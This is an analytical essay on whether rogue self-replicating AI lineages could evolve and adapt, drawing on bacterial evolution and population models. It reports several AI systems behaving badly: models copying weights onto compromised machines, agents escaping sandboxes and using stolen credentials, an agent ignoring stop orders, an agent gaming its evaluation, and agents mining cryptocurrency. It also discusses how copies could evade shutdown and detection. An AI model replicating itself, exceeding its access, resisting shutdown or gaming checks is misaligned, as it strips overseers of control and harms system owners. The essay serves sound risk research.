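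| Model | Whose weights it copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 |

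The Claude and GPT models run on company servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a different model. Only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, reproduced themselves. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 attempts but produced a working copy in only nine, so setting up in the new host was harder than getting in.

Copies could also make further copies. In one trial, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, a chain of copies had reached machines in the United States, Finland and India, each launched by the one before it. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

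This is copying with inheritance, since every copy received the same weights and instructions. The larger Qwen model's copies also differed slightly, because each set up its files and start-up scripts differently. Nobody tested whether these differences were inherited or helped a copy to reproduce, so there is no evidence of selection. In a longer series of trials with that model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first stage to 9 and then 6 per cent. But the targets changed between stages, so the fall does not show that the copies were deteriorating.

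The conditions were easy, because the researchers told each agent to copy itself, gave it the target's address, and left one simple weakness in a machine with no defences. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding vulnerable computers with graphics processors powerful enough to run large models.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used a more varied environment to test a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between computers. The worm relied on a language model, and they released it in an isolated network of 33 machines that they had deliberately given common weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to about 20 machines on average and reached up to seven generations.

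Only machines with strong graphics processors could run the worm's model. Copies on smaller devices sent their queries to those machines, so the population had two roles, one dependent on the other. The two groups were not ecotypes, because a copy's role depended on the machine it landed on and was not inherited. The worm also exploited three weaknesses made public after its model's training had ended, by reading about them as it ran. A single copy can thus adjust to new conditions without mutation or selection, which a bacterium can do only within narrow limits.

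Smaller models could widen the hosting niche. In Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models on cheap internet-connected hardware. Nolan (2026) gives smart televisions and ovens as examples of such hardware in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, which is larger, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests.

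Zhou and Freeman expect a population on such devices to grow slowly, doubling over days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. Small size also weakens the common objection that copying a model would be easy to notice. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a security expert, Watkins, who points out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would be conspicuous. A model with 9 billion weights, heavily compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up less than 5 gigabytes.

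*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative", because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. This appears to contradict the results above, but the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, before any of the 2026 tests. Its other criticism, that no study it reviewed gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use, still applies to tests on a network that researchers have filled with known weaknesses.

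A model that can replicate may still not try to. According to Air and colleagues, success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but no model tried to replicate spontaneously. In other experiments, models did try under particular pressures, for example when researchers told them that another model would replace them.

### Break-ins without copies

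Some AI agents have entered computers without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out complex cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for information they needed for their task (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

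Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major escapes from test environments by early September and objects to the word "rogue" because it suggests human motives. A rogue AI lineage need not have motives, but it must copy itself. In the two OpenAI incidents, the agents used other people's machines to get something done, but the reports mention no copying and nothing suggests that the agents left descendants there. News coverage in October and November 2026 reported new laboratory measurements but, as far as is known, no AI system replicating in the wild.

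### Paying for computing power

A system that rents its computers must earn at least what they cost. Air and colleagues put the rent for a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. To multiply, the system would have to earn more, because each new copy needs money before it earns any. Stealing computing power avoids the rent but increases the risk of shutdown.

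Documented cases fall far short of this standard. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude manage an automated shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, and Anthropic supplied both the premises and the model. People also run automated trading programs with real funds, but the owners provide the capital and decide which versions to keep, so any selection is closer to breeding than to natural selection.

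In the case closest to cryptojacking, an experimental agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba diverted computing power from the system it was running on to mine cryptocurrency, according to the opinion piece *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026). Why it did so remains unclear. Neither Krueger nor Live Science reports that the agent spent the proceeds on its own upkeep or copied itself.

Krueger counts the mining as one of three incidents in three weeks and calls them a pattern. In another, an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. In the third, an agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails and ignored orders to stop. But Live Science traces the mining to a study from December 2025, at least two months before those three weeks began, so the cluster partly reflects when the news came out.

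As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have documented an AI agent that covered its own computing costs without human help. The agents that Qi and colleagues studied did pay rent and go bankrupt, but their currency existed only inside the experiment.

### Personas that users pass on

The best-documented copying outside laboratories is of text, and people do much of it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) examined hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. The chatbots had taken on similar personas, with a mystical interest in spirals and their own consciousness. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge from the start of April. Nearly all the cases in the surge began with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

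Many of these users published short prompts called "seeds", often using text the chatbot had written, that were meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats. They also made "spores", longer files that described a particular persona so that it could continue in a new conversation or on a different company's model. Most users kept their spores to themselves, but some distributed them widely.

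Pasting a seed copies it exactly, but the persona it produces can vary because the model and the user also shape it. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model, ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the right sort. Strings of symbols that the personas exchanged were less reliable. When Lopez asked several models to interpret one string, their readings shared a few broad themes, such as freedom of thought, but differed in most details, and one model found no meaning in it.

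It is much less clear whether selection took place. Lopez read public posts and did not measure how often each seed spread, so there is no evidence that some versions left more descendants than others. The personas might also resemble one another without sharing an ancestor. Gizmodo suggests that the chatbots were probably repeating cult-like language from their training data. Some of Lopez's findings also support independent origins. GPT-4o produced the personas without a seed, and the surge came soon after the model's 27 March update. This change in the personas' habitat could therefore explain much of the increase.

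Researchers could test for common descent by looking for arbitrary details, such as an odd phrase or a spelling mistake, that pass from one seed to the next. Lopez has invited users to submit their personas to an archive. If the archive recorded dates and sources, it could serve much the same purpose as the LTEE's frozen samples.

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to these cases, argues that the thing that replicates is the pattern of information and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A pattern could spread aggressively even if every persona it produced were friendly. The essay treats the routes by which patterns spread as separate niches:

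- In a long relationship with one user, a pattern does best if the user stays well enough to keep coming back.
- A pattern that spreads through public posts can harm the user more, as long as the user goes on posting.
- Text that ends up in the training data of future models can keep spreading after the user has stopped altogether.
- When AI systems pass text directly to one another, selection no longer favours patterns that spare people.

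According to the essay, trade-offs between these routes should produce specialised strains, much as trade-offs separate ecotypes. It also describes two obstacles: texts can mix freely, which could blur the differences between strains, and developers replace their models every few months, so a pattern adapted to one model may lose its habitat.

Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, fit the first route, but companies decide which versions to run. A reader commenting on *Persona Parasitology* suggested that training a model to hold users' attention could by itself favour vague spiritual talk. If so, the selection would happen during the company's training. The company would then distribute the result to millions of users, without any lineage outside human control.

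### Agents made of text files

A newer kind of agent could copy itself without a human pasting the text. OpenClaw is free software that runs a language model on a user's behalf for long periods. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that a set of text files defines each agent's behaviour. One file describes the agent's personality and values, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. The agents also install tools, fix errors and write down what they learn.

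*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) points out that these files total only about 50 kilobytes, less than one two-millionth the size of Air and colleagues' larger Qwen model (119 gigabytes). An agent might copy them to another computer and start a second agent there. The second agent would inherit any notes and tools the first had acquired, whereas a bacterium generally passes on its mutations but not what happened to it during its life.

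The post describes a threat model rather than an actual case. Its author expects early versions to send requests to a leading commercial model instead of running their own. They would then depend on an account that somebody had to pay for and that the provider could close. Even if the agent's files were easy to copy, it would still depend on one company's servers to run the model.

Networks of such agents can also host simpler replicators. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawWorm*, count more than 40,000 active OpenClaw agents and demonstrate an attack that copies itself from one agent to another. Only the attack reproduced, and the agents were its hosts, as Reddit users and their chatbots may be for a seed.

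### How malware changed its income

Some families of ordinary malware have survived a change of financial niche. Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing online banking details. Its operators later used it to install other gangs' malware for a fee. TrickBot began with bank fraud in 2016 and later gave ransomware gangs access to victims' computers.

Human programmers moved both families to a new source of income because they could see that it paid better, and both kept spreading. This resembles a lineage entering a new niche, and it involved some selection, since security companies blocked certain versions and the operators built on those that still got through. But people made every variant deliberately, so the variation did not come from random copying errors.

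Classic worms also depend on their human designers. Guan and colleagues note that each worm carries a fixed set of attacks chosen in advance, so patching the weaknesses they exploit stops its spread. Emotet and TrickBot show that a software lineage can move between financial niches when skilled people redesign it, but they provide little evidence about how often unguided variation would produce such a move. A lineage of capable AI agents might fall somewhere between human redesign and unguided variation, since an agent could rewrite its own tools on purpose.

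### Scenarios and their dates

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on the scenario *AI 2027*, is the most detailed published story about rogue AI populations. In it, an AI system that can replicate without human control appears in early 2026, and the first wave of rogue AIs starts about six months later, after the release of a capable model with open weights. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue AIs. About 70 per cent focus on earning money, 20 per cent on cyberwarfare, 7 per cent on miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent on destruction.

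The technical part of the forecast has held up better than the rest. By May 2026, open-weight models could break into an easy target and install working copies of themselves, but the predicted population has not appeared. People would very probably have noticed a hundred thousand systems, many of them committing crimes to fund themselves, although they might have missed a few dozen.

The scenario attributes the growth largely to people, who release most of the early systems and often give them starting funds. Later, a company's stronger model leaks and quickly replaces most of the existing population. In biological terms this is a sweep by an immigrant, since the improvement comes from the company's laboratory and not from evolution among the rogue systems.

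Ulrich argues in *AI and Ethics* that cloud platforms, shared software and cryptocurrency already supply the conditions for evolution in software, and tells three stories about where this could lead. In the first, coding agents modify themselves. OpenClaw agents, which edit their own files, already resemble these a little. In the second, companion chatbots seek resources, which goes well beyond the personas Lopez described. In the third, trading bots gain legal leverage by operating through companies, and no documented case comes close to that.

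GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group of experts how likely it was that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, about the scale of the NotPetya worm in 2017. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI systems with the relevant abilities were widely available. No AI-driven attack of that size had become public by early December 2026, but one year without such an attack doesn't refute a probability estimate. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate, and that forecast is still open.

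*Persona Parasitology* makes the most direct prediction about diversification, that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to its own route or audience. It says that if the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, this would count against strong selection. Nobody appears to have published the survey needed to check. The essay also notes that there may have been too few generations. If a seed takes a week to produce the next one, a year allows about 52 generations, which the bacteria in an LTEE flask complete in eight days.

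## Would a rogue AI lineage escape a plateau by changing niche?

No one has yet observed a rogue AI lineage's adaptation slow down, or recover after a move to a new niche. Any answer therefore depends on models and on how closely the lineage's circumstances would match those of the bacteria. Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems would evolve by natural selection at all.

### Breeding, ecosystems and going feral

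The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 that AI may soon evolve in this way. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints their abstract, which distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people control which systems reproduce and decide what counts as success. A rogue AI lineage would belong to the "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment.

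They also argue that imperfect containment removes only the copies it can catch, so it selects for copies that evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes and accepts this argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. If it is right, a lineage under attack might keep finding beneficial changes without a new niche, because every improvement in the defences would move the optimum. Sweeps could then continue indefinitely, as in the Red Queen models.

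But Boudry doubts that AI systems are close to this situation. *The Selfish Machine?*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Friederich, compares the development of AI with domestication. Dog breeding involves variation, inheritance and selection, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders kept aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich therefore think the important question is who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they can select against the selfish ones.

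They add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal. They also agree that systems that copied themselves without supervision could "go feral" and pose a grave danger.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find the comparison between AI development and domestication falsely reassuring. Breeders mostly select animals and plants for traits that do not affect how easily people can control them, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which does. Anyone can also copy and modify a model with open weights, even if the company that made it selected for obedience.

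Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than human players without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program cannot act outside the game. Boudry's better reply is that breeders with different aims, like the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without a central plan, make it less likely that all lineages evolve towards the same selfish type. However, this applies only while people choose what to copy, and by definition they no longer make that choice for a rogue lineage.

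Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in some cases without explicit instructions. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but say that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They also cite the precautionary principle, arguing that if the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This argument is a reason to regulate, but it does not indicate how fast a rogue lineage would adapt.

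In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for a measurable test of when a system has become evolvable. Without one, the two sides can disagree about which scenario the same system belongs to.

If some AI systems go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, which neither side has won. The comparison supports the idea that defenders can keep up with attackers, although people design most of the changes in both malware and antivirus software.

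A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs keep many traits of domestic dogs because they inherit the genes that breeders selected in their ancestors. An AI lineage descended from a helpful, obedient model might likewise inherit habits that hold it back, as the broken *fuzY* gene held back fuzzy spreaders.

### Could defenders shut it down?

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered whether rogue agents could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, its researchers concluded that such agents could earn significant revenue illegally, for example in existing scam markets, and obtain graphics processors through unofficial channels. They thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden clusters. Even so,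 METR gave lower priority to a specific evaluation threshold for this threat and focused on more basic abilities, including the ability to adapt.

In early 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the central finding was that the agents could plausibly have set up small rogue deployments and had a motive to do so, but could not have protected them well against people trying to shut them down. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that companies train agents to solve problems aggressively by whatever means they can find, which may include taking more computing power. An agent could therefore have a motive to set up a rogue deployment without wishing to survive.

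The two assessments are compatible because the first considered hidden clusters that authorities would have to find, and the second considered deployments inside companies that control the machines. Companies have released stronger models since the second assessment, so its conclusion about robustness may be out of date.

### When a population can grow in a new niche

To last in any niche without outside help, a population must replace its losses. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express this condition in a simple model. A population contains N active AI systems, each of which tries to add more systems once in every interval of length τ. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ systems on average. Over the same interval, a fraction μ of the existing systems is lost, for example because someone shuts them down or their money runs out. The population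 then changes according to

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The lineage grows if additions, κq, exceed losses, μ, so q must be greater than μ/κ. A copy counts as an addition only if it is running and can help add others, so a file of weights on a stolen server does not count.

If each success adds two systems (κ = 2) and a tenth of the population disappears per interval (μ = 0.1), the threshold is q = 0.05. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real population.

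| | Old niche | New niche |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Additions per system per interval (κq) | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Losses per system per interval (μ) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Growth rate per interval | +0.30 | −0.04 |

The population in the old niche doubles about every 2.3 intervals, while the one in the new niche halves about every 17. A hundred systems that moved to the new niche would dwindle to about one after 115 intervals. The population there could persist only if more systems kept arriving from the old niche. Four arrivals per interval would sustain a population of 100 by replacing its net loss. That population would disappear if the arrivals stopped, although an outside observer might think the lineage had colonized the new niche.

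A shrinking population might still adapt in time. Without resupply, the hundred systems would produce about 150 new ones before they died out. If one new system in a thousand had a heritable change that raised q above 0.05, there would be about a 14 per cent chance of at least one such system appearing, and defenders might shut it down before it multiplied. With four arrivals per interval, the population would keep producing six new systems per interval, and a suitable change would appear about once every 167 intervals on average. An old niche that keeps supplying migrants can therefore give a lineage time to adapt to a new one.

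### Strength in numbers

In this first version of the model, population size does not affect whether the population grows. It does if the systems cooperate. In Crawley and Tanaka's second version, all N systems make one joint attempt per interval, and a success adds κN systems. A larger group can explore more ways of breaking in, so its chance of success is higher:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β).

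Here p₀ is the measured success rate of a group of size N₀, and β describes how much the systems gain from cooperation. In one example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs a 20 per cent success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group lowers its chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent of its previous value, so the population needs about 463 members to break even. Below that size it shrinks, and above it the population grows even if the individual systems don't improve.

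Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. Crawley and Tanaka warn that a laboratory could test 16 agents, find that their numbers would decline, and wrongly conclude that a thousand would be safe.

Estimates of the critical size are very uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents exploiting known software weaknesses, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. As β rises across that range, the critical size in their example falls from about 1,800 to about 90. Each fit used only three data points, and the task did not involve adding systems to a population. If members of large groups inevitably got in one another's way, growth could also stop at some upper size. In one such version of the model, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

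Cooperation could make a large difference in the new niche of the worked case. If 0.03 is the success rate of a group of 16 cooperating systems and β is again 0.035, the population would reach the 5 per cent threshold with only 29 members.

That figure is probably too low, because a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. The whole group shrinks by 10 per cent after a failure and nearly triples after a success. At a success rate of 5 per cent, the average size of many such groups would stay constant, but only because a few lucky ones grew enormously while the typical group shrank. A typical group would need a success rate of about 9 per cent to maintain its size, which in this case takes about 100 members.

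### Larger is not better adapted

A lineage that enters a new niche may grow because it has more resources or become better adapted because it faces new selection, and these effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a new source of computing power lets each success in the old niche add three systems instead of two. The growth rate there rises from 0.3 to 0.5, although the systems have not changed. Suppose instead that a heritable improvement spreads through the new niche and raises q from 0.03 to 0.04. The systems there are better adapted, but their numbers still fall, at a rate of 0.02 per interval.

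Crawley and Tanaka's model covers only the first effect. It keeps the mix of systems fixed, so no variant can displace another, and it assumes that resources do not run out. Crawley and Tanaka use "fitness" to mean the population's growth rate, which can rise without any type gaining an advantage over a competitor. So their "takeoff" is an escape from a limit on population size, not from a plateau in adaptation.

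When *E. coli* began to use citrate, the extra food supported more cells, and selection changed enough to reverse some earlier adaptations to glucose. To separate these two effects in a rogue AI lineage, investigators would need copies from different dates, not just counts of infected machines. They could run an early and a late copy in isolation, with the same simulated niche and resources, and compare how often each succeeded.

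Population growth and adaptation can also reinforce each other, because a larger population produces more variants. Growth that began without any adaptation might therefore speed up adaptation later.

### How the conditions compare with the bacteria

A lineage needs heritable differences before a new niche can restart its evolution, as happens in some bacteria. Bacteria acquire these differences through copying errors, but software can check a copy against the original and discard a faulty one. Hintze's exact copies of model weights had no differences for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich point out that nobody knows whether most variation in AI lineages would come from errors or deliberate changes. Agents that pass on their notes, tools and instructions could easily acquire heritable differences, though mostly through learning rather than random mutation.

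A vacant niche must also be within reach. Poorly protected computers and stolen cloud accounts provide some openings, but humans already occupy the scam markets. Boudry adds that feral AI systems would have to compete with human-controlled ones. In still tubes, a resident wrinkly type kept equally capable newcomers rare simply because it was already abundant. Established criminals might have a similar advantage, though cheaper labour could help AI systems displace them. Social niches can also vanish, as when a company withdraws the model that a persona depends on.

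Hosting comes closest to the kind of trade-off that keeps bacterial types separate. A model small enough for a smart television will generally be less capable than one that needs a large graphics processor, and the larger model cannot fit on the television by learning a new skill. Financial and social niches may have weaker trade-offs. An agent can store instructions for online fraud beside instructions for companionship and load whichever it needs, using almost no extra resources. Still, too many instructions may interfere with each other. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, specialists multiplied while a generalist with an overloaded prompt did not.

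Bacteria have a large advantage in population size. An LTEE flask starts each day with about five million cells, whereas the experimental computer worm reached about 20 machines. By the rule in McDonald's review, selection in a population of 100 cannot act effectively on advantages smaller than about 1 per cent. In a small AI population, the kind of small random improvements that account for much of late adaptation in the LTEE would therefore mostly be lost or spread by chance. Such a population would need large improvements, and would be more likely to get them through deliberate changes than random ones.

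The LTEE bacteria also evolved for decades without enemies. If a rogue lineage produced one generation a day and defenders closed its niche after a month, it would have 30 generations to adapt. A variant that started as 1 per cent of the population and left 10 per cent more copies per generation than the rest would need about 48 generations to reach half.

Defenders can also strengthen selection, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn. The worked case shows how. Suppose a variant in the old niche is only half as likely to be shut down as an ordinary copy:

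| Ordinary copies lost per interval | Growth rate of ordinary copies | Growth rate of the variant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| 50% | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| 90% | −0.50 | −0.05 |

A moderate crackdown makes the variant's advantage five times as large and leaves it as the only type still growing. A severe one increases that advantage further, but both types die out. Imperfect control can therefore eliminate a lineage if it is strong enough to make even the best evaders decline before they improve further. Public health campaigns have rarely managed this. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated.

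### Learning a new way of life

Unlike the bacteria, a capable AI agent may not need to evolve to enter a new niche. The *E. coli* lineage took more than 30,000 generations to begin using citrate, although it was available all along. A general agent can read how an unfamiliar system works, try several approaches and keep the one that succeeds. The experimental worm did this when it exploited weaknesses made public after its model's training ended. An agent might therefore switch from running scams to selling software within a day, with no change in its weights and no variant replacing another.

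It could then pass the skill to its relatives. A useful mutation in a bacterium normally spreads only as that bacterium's descendants multiply, whereas an agent could send the same instructions to every copy that can receive them. Copies in the old niche would gain access to the new one without having to be replaced. If all of them could use both niches, the lineage would still be a single type with a wider range of behavior.

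An AI system could work out which function it lacked, then find and add code that provides it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that acquire resistance genes from other lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, says that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

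Boudry and Friederich emphasize a different consequence of the same facts. When lineages share improvements freely, their family tree becomes tangled and natural selection weakens. Capable systems outside human control might even plan their own development. The two views are compatible, because sharing and planning could make a rogue population more dangerous while making its evolution less like that of bacteria.

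In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how large the difference in speed might be. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. Individuals that choose the other leave no offspring. A lineage whose members always choose the same action will eventually die out, so a lineage does best in the long run by dividing its members between the two. If the first action succeeds in 60 per cent of generations, 60 per cent of the members should choose it.

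At the start, the environment changes so that the first action succeeds 60 per cent of the time instead of 40. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage that chooses it 60 per cent of the time, while everyone else still chooses it 40 per cent of the time. Lo and Zhao measure how much long-run growth the population loses by being poorly adapted, then calculate how long it takes to eliminate 99 per cent of that loss:

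| How the population adapts | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| Selection, learning and search, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Selection, learning and search, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Under selection alone, the well-adapted lineage first has to become common, which takes longer the rarer it is at the start. If it is absent, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation. With inherited learning, the other individuals close a tenth of the remaining gap each generation. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so 99 per cent of the loss is gone once the gap has shrunk to a tenth of its original size, which takes about 22 generations. With search, agents also try changes that each close up to half of the gap, and keep the best one before they learn further.

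Learning also weakens selection, because as the learners catch up, the two lineages behave more and more alike, until neither has much advantage over the other. This suggests that a rogue AI lineage could improve rapidly in a new niche without a sweep, since the original copies would learn the new behaviour instead of being replaced.

But the exact speeds depend on numbers that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration, and Lo and Zhao assumed that every change the agents try is in the right direction. The environment also has only one best behaviour, so the model cannot show whether learning would merge two specialists in different niches. A hardware trade-off, for instance, would remain however well the systems learned.

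### Where separate types could still form

According to Lo and Zhao, agents that improve towards the wrong target approach it as quickly as they would the right one, and searching harder only gets them there sooner. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine improved towards the wrong target when it got a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluation used to detect made-up tool use, without solving the underlying problem.

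In the model, only selection can correct such an error, and it does so slowly. Suppose the agents aim to choose the first action 55 per cent of the time instead of the ideal 60. A lineage that behaves ideally then has a long-run advantage of about 0.5 per cent per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations on average to make up half the population. Against rivals that stayed at 40 per cent, it would need about 115 generations.

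Selection would matter most for traits that agents cannot judge correctly for themselves. Avoiding detection is a likely example. An agent can measure how much money a scam brings in, but a copy that investigators shut down may never learn which habit exposed it and cannot warn the others. Copies without that habit would survive more often, even if none of them knew why. For such traits, the evolution that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear could continue alongside rapid learning.

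Sharing may also be incomplete. Messages between copies could expose them to defenders, so a cautious lineage might split into groups that rarely communicate. Skills that depend on changes to the weights would not transfer easily between models of different sizes. Even extensive sharing may not prevent specialization. The *E. coli* strains in the mouse gut remained distinct even though viruses carried genes from one to the other.

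The niche would probably determine whether the lineage split into separate types. If the new niche required a skill that could be written down and used by any copy, a stalled lineage might start growing again within days without splitting. If the niche required a different size of model, or if success there depended on habits that no agent could evaluate, a specialized branch could form and continue to adapt on its own. Investigators could tell which had happened by checking whether copies still in the old niche also had the new skill, as they would if the lineage had remained one type. If it had split, only one branch would have the skill or habit, and that branch would have grown mainly by leaving more descendants than its relatives in the new niche.
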